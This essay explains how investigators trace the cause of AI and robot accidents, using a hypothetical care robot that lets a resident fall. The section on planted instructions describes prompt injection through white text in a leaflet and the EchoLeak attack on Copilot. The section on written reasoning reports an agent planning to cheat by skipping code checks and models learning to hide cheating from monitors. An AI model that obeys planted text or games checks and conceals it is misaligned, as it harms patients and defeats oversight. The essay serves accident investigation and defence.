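Ezell and colleagues divide causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, which helps an investigator decide which records to ask for. System factors include the training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and *scaffolding*, the code that passes information between the model and its tools. Contextual factors concern the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are grouped by stage, in the order a system handles a situation. The robot might fail to notice the walking frame (observation), notice it but mistake it for a chair (understanding), recognise that Mr Hale was not holding it and release him anyway (decision-making), or send a badly formed command to its hands (action execution).

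Most of the records that Ezell and colleagues want kept each help to identify only one type of cause. Users' requests and tool records help with contextual factors, and a list of changes to the software helps with system factors. Cognitive errors are harder to test for, because investigators need the model's written reasoning and outputs, with the time of each, or enough access to the system to reconstruct the event. A manufacturer could hand over all its technical documentation and investigators could still be unable to check whether the robot misjudged Mr Hale's position.

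This framework has some gaps when applied to a robot. Its list of causes includes tools that do not work as intended, which could cover a robot's hand, but it has no entry for a thief with a valid login. The manager's rule could count as a system factor or a contextual one. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise choosing whichever group suggests a useful correction.

An investigator can compare the five explanations side by side, as with the shutdown in Saudi Arabia, and ask what each would have left behind:

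| Explanation | Record that tests it | Supports it | Excludes it | Lost without the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's misjudgement | The model's full input, written reasoning and output | Correct information, no contrary instruction, and an output to open the hands | An output to keep the hands closed | Investigators can reach this explanation only by eliminating the others |
| Manager's rule | Dated versions of the standing instructions, with the name of whoever changed them | The rule was in force that afternoon | The manager added it later, or never | The manager could delete the rule that evening without leaving a trace |
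| Planted text | The full text of every document the model read, not only the file names | The hidden sentence | No such sentence in anything the model read | An outsider's act looks like a misjudgement |
| Stolen account | Requests sent through the app, with the device, network address and time | A request to let go, from a device the nurse has never used | No such request | A thief's request looks like the nurse's own |
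| Hardware fault | Commanded and measured positions of the hands | The hands opened against their command | The hands followed their command | Only the motor itself is left to examine, if nobody has replaced it |

The positions of the hands are the best place to start, because they distinguish a hardware fault from the other four explanations and can be checked without understanding the model. If the hands moved as commanded, the investigator can work backwards through the model's input to see what might have led to that command.

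Two of the explanations can be true together. The hidden sentence could work only if the model treated a leaflet as a source of orders, so the outsider's text and the model's misjudgement would be inputs to the same AND gate. Arguably, the model also misjudged if it followed the manager's rule or the thief's request instead of the care plan.

Finding a suspicious instruction does not prove that it caused the fall. To test that, engineers can run the same version of the model on the recorded input many times, with and without the instruction, while nobody is near the robot. They also need the original settings, including the *temperature*, which controls how random the output is. If the model orders the hands to open in 17 of 20 reruns with the leaflet unchanged and in 1 of 20 without the white sentence, the sentence was very probably a cause. If the counts are 17 and 16, somebody tried to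 make AI systems hurt patients, but Mr Hale would probably have fallen anyway.

The evidence for such a test may be split among the care home, the robot's manufacturer and the company that runs the language model. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A care home has good reason to want such an agreement because the inputs contain its residents' medical details. But if Mr Hale's family first complained after six weeks, the model company might have no records to provide. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where an incident would be more likely or more serious, which would include a machine that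 holds frail people upright. On the day of a fall, the home should ask the other two companies to preserve their records, and it should log who handles them.

### Instructions planted by an outsider

Security specialists call the trick with the leaflet *prompt injection*. An attacker puts instructions into material that a model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had written them. The attacker does not need an account, a password or any access to the robot. Every login in the home's records would belong to the right person, so checking the logins, which might have exposed the Saudi intruders, would not reveal this attack.

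Ezell and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a real weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential information without any action by the user. Researchers reported the weakness and Microsoft corrected it. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The first failure probably calls for clearer labels on where each piece of text came from, while the second calls for different training.

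A leaflet can also mislead a robot without anybody meaning harm. Many patients should practise standing without support, and a leaflet could properly tell them to do so. If the model applied that advice to Mr Hale, the fault would lie with the model or whoever filed the leaflet, not with the author. White text addressed to AI systems is much harder to explain innocently, so the investigator needs the original file, including its formatting.

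Even the original file shows only that somebody planted the sentence. The sender's email account may have been stolen. The leaflet may also have gone to hundreds of care homes, in which case its author may never have heard of Mr Hale.

Ezell and colleagues' examples of planted instructions involve leaked data and unauthorised purchases, not injuries. Outsiders took control of physical machinery at Maroochy and the Saudi plant, but neither system used AI. An investigator of Mr Hale's fall would have to combine the lessons from those two cases about tracing a command with the lessons from EchoLeak about hidden text.

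### A flight recorder for robots

Robert Williams, who died at a Ford casting plant in January 1979, is believed to be the first person killed by a robot. Factories usually keep industrial robots in safety cages, but a care robot works within reach of untrained people. In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues proposed that care robots should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder.

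Winfield and colleagues illustrated their method with an invented case in which an elderly woman named Rose falls in her kitchen and her robot fails to raise the alarm. Her neighbour does not remember seeing the robot, and a paramedic thinks it was wandering aimlessly. The robot's recorder shows that it kept losing its wireless connection to the hub that carried data from the home's fall sensors, and that it had been asking aloud for help with the connection. Rose's alarm bracelet depended on the same hub, so it would not have worked even if she had been wearing it. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause her fall but failed in one of its main duties afterwards. They recommend a backup connection that alerts an engineer instead of Rose. Because Winfield and colleagues also invented the recorder's data, the case does not test their method.

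Winfield, Webb and colleagues later staged an accident with real equipment, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024). Volunteers acted out the scene in a warehouse in February 2024. One volunteer, "Paul", wore an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer's arms to lift. He argued with a colleague, "Mike", who fell and hurt his back. Paul then kept lifting alone and ended up on the floor after a box fell on his face. Two other volunteers, who did not know the script, interviewed everyone and read the recorder's data.

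The investigators were highly confident in their explanation of Paul's accident. All the recorded values had dropped to zero at the time, which they took as proof that the exoskeleton had lost power. The zeros alone could also have meant that the recorder had lost contact with the sensors, but Paul said the device had stopped responding, and the organisers confirmed that they had planned the power cut. Nobody can confirm the cause of a real accident this way, which is a strong argument for staging accidents.

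Mike's fall was harder to explain. He claimed that Paul had deliberately pushed him using the exoskeleton's extra strength, but Paul denied pushing him at all. The recorder showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which favoured Paul, but it took only one reading a second and might have missed a quick shove. A fault that day had also stopped it from storing the signals from Paul's muscles, which control the device. Without them, the recorder could not show what Paul was trying to make the exoskeleton do. The investigators reached no firm conclusion.

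Winfield and colleagues concluded that the recorder had played a critical role. They had an interest in that finding because they had developed the recorder. The scuffle supports the finding but also shows the recorder's limits, because the investigators were stuck where its data ran out.

In between, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a first draft of an open standard for the recorder. It has fields for commanded and actual motor positions, camera images, sound, text commands and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. The draft would help with some parts of Mr Hale's case and leave others open:

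- Commanded and actual positions have separate fields, so the recorder could expose a failed motor.
- Among the robot's operating data, the clock time is compulsory but the sensor readings, motor positions and decisions are optional. This allows for robots with different equipment, but it also means that a nearly empty record could meet the standard.
- A text command has a field, but its sender does not. A manufacturer could add one, and without it the recorder could not distinguish the nurse from the thief.
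- When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest, so a robot that goes back to work after an accident gradually erases the evidence.
- Each record carries a hash, which would reveal accidental damage. It offers little protection against a deliberate change, because an intruder who alters a record can simply recalculate the hash.

Later standards have moved towards such records but have not yet settled what a robot must keep. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on AI in physical machines, still called for future standards to require a black box that stores a robot's sensor input and, if possible, its reasoning in the minutes before an accident. But it warns that the box would give hackers another place to steal private data from. In May 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) announced plans for a standard on humanoid robots.

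Logging standards for AI systems in general are further along. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international standard had reached its final draft and a European one was open for comment, but neither was finished. Both support the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems record events automatically. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the European draft covers external changes, such as a change of user, and internal ones, such as sensor values. It leaves makers to decide which events to log, based on their own risk assessment, so a maker that never considered sabotage might not record the details that would reveal it.

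Insurers could enforce good record-keeping sooner than regulators. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim involving AI. A care home that might have to wait for its payout would have a reason to ask about a robot's logs before buying it. Several of the paper's contributors work for insurers, which have a financial interest in what the cause is found to be, since they may not have to pay if it falls outside the policy.

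### Programs that search for the faulty step

Some systems divide a task among several AI agents that exchange messages, and reading their logs by hand takes a long time. Researchers have been testing whether language models can do part of this work. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked another company, Hugging Face.

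Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems of this kind, mostly in answering questions using the web and files. In each failed run, they looked for the *decisive error*, the earliest step that would have made the run succeed if it had been corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. This applies the counterfactual test to a log.

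Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and the decisive step responsible for each failure, and each was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. Language models then tried to identify the same agents and steps from the logs. They read each log all at once, read it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error. The best methods named the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the decisive step in 14.2 per cent.

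Better logs improve these results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that developers could not reliably identify the source of at least 21 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' failures, because the logs held what the agents wrote but not what they had received. They recorded 220 new failures with both inputs and outputs. With the full record, their main method identified the responsible agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the step where the failure occurred in 30.3 per cent. Without the inputs and background information, it identified the step in only 17 per cent. Letting the program rerun the system to check its conclusions raised the full-record figure for steps only to 33.3 per cent.

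The two studies also define the responsible agent differently. Suppose one agent plans Mr Hale's afternoon and wrongly schedules him to stand without support, a second agent that checks plans against care records approves it, and he falls. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the planner is responsible because its error came first. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the checker is responsible because the mistake could still be corrected until the checker missed it. Correcting either error would have prevented the fall. If two companies had supplied the agents, each would prefer the definition that made the other's agent responsible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids this problem by allowing several defensible answers for one failure, which is closer to how accident investigators work.

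A high score can also be misleading. If the decisive step were the first one in 30 per cent of a set of logs, a program that always answered "step one" would score 30 per cent without reading them. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports how much a method improves on a guess based on position alone.

Stronger models than the ones in these experiments are now available, and parts of the task have become easier. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes one benchmark's single-agent failures because programs already get nearly all of them right. That benchmark's failures are synthetic, and real ones can be longer and messier. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 long runs that failed without anyone planting an error, which should make it a harder test.

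A stronger model cannot make up for information missing from the log. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted errors that surfaced only several steps later, much as a wrong room number recorded in the morning could send a robot to the wrong resident that afternoon. They gave five leading models the same runs with different parts of the log removed. With complete logs, the models found the step where the error began 33.8 to 97.2 per cent of the time. When the logs showed only details such as the type, order and status of events, the models still recognised nearly every failure but found its origin at most 0.5 per cent of the time. They never found it when only the content of the agents' decisions was removed. A care home's dashboard could therefore correctly report that something had gone wrong with the robot without helping investigators find out why.

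Zhu and Pu also gave the models pairs of runs that looked identical but had different origins, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Two of the five models named a single origin every time, even when told to check whether the evidence was sufficient. For the other three, the instruction reduced the rate of such unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points. Before using a program of this kind, investigators can test it on a few cases where the evidence doesn't reveal the origin, and reject it if it always names one.

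Robots can fail in ways that a text log cannot explain. *RoboQuest* (2026) tested physical agents that ran on three current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Most of their failures came from exploration and decisions, and the agents performed the same physical skills reliably when the researchers gave them the hidden information. Some never looked for the evidence they needed, while others had it and acted against it, for example by misreading a label. In Mr Hale's case, this is the difference between a robot that never opened the care plan and one that opened it and let go anyway. But the researchers could not always tell whether an agent had failed to foresee the result of a movement or had hit an object by accident. A care robot's maker would need to record forces and positions as well as text to tell a bad decision from a movement error.

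### Why written reasoning is not a confession

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this is often the most readable part of the log. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which one of OpenAI's agents wrote out a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. An investigator who found a similar plan in the care robot's log might be tempted to stop investigating.

A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of why it acted than a person's confession. People usually know why they acted and have little to gain from admitting a fault, but neither reason for trusting a confession applies to a model. Its written reasoning is more output from the same system, and Ezell and colleagues note that it does not always match the process that produced the action. Suppose the robot's log contains the line "Mr Hale is upright and steady, so I can release him." The model may have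 misread the camera image, or it may have followed the hidden sentence in the leaflet and produced an ordinary explanation afterwards.

The model's reasoning is better evidence of what the model received than of why it acted. If the white sentence appears there, the model almost certainly received it, which links the leaflet to the robot even if someone has since deleted the file. If the sentence does not appear, the leaflet may still have caused the action, because a model can be influenced by text it does not mention, and an attacker can instruct it not to mention the text. Investigators should test each explanation the reasoning suggests by removing the suspected cause and rerunning the model.

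Training can also damage this evidence. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found that penalising a model heavily for writing about cheating can lead it to hide its cheating instead of stopping. A log that shows no bad plan is therefore weaker evidence if the developer trained the model this way. The investigator of Mr Hale's fall should ask the model company whether it did. The answer would be in the training records, which the care home has never seen.
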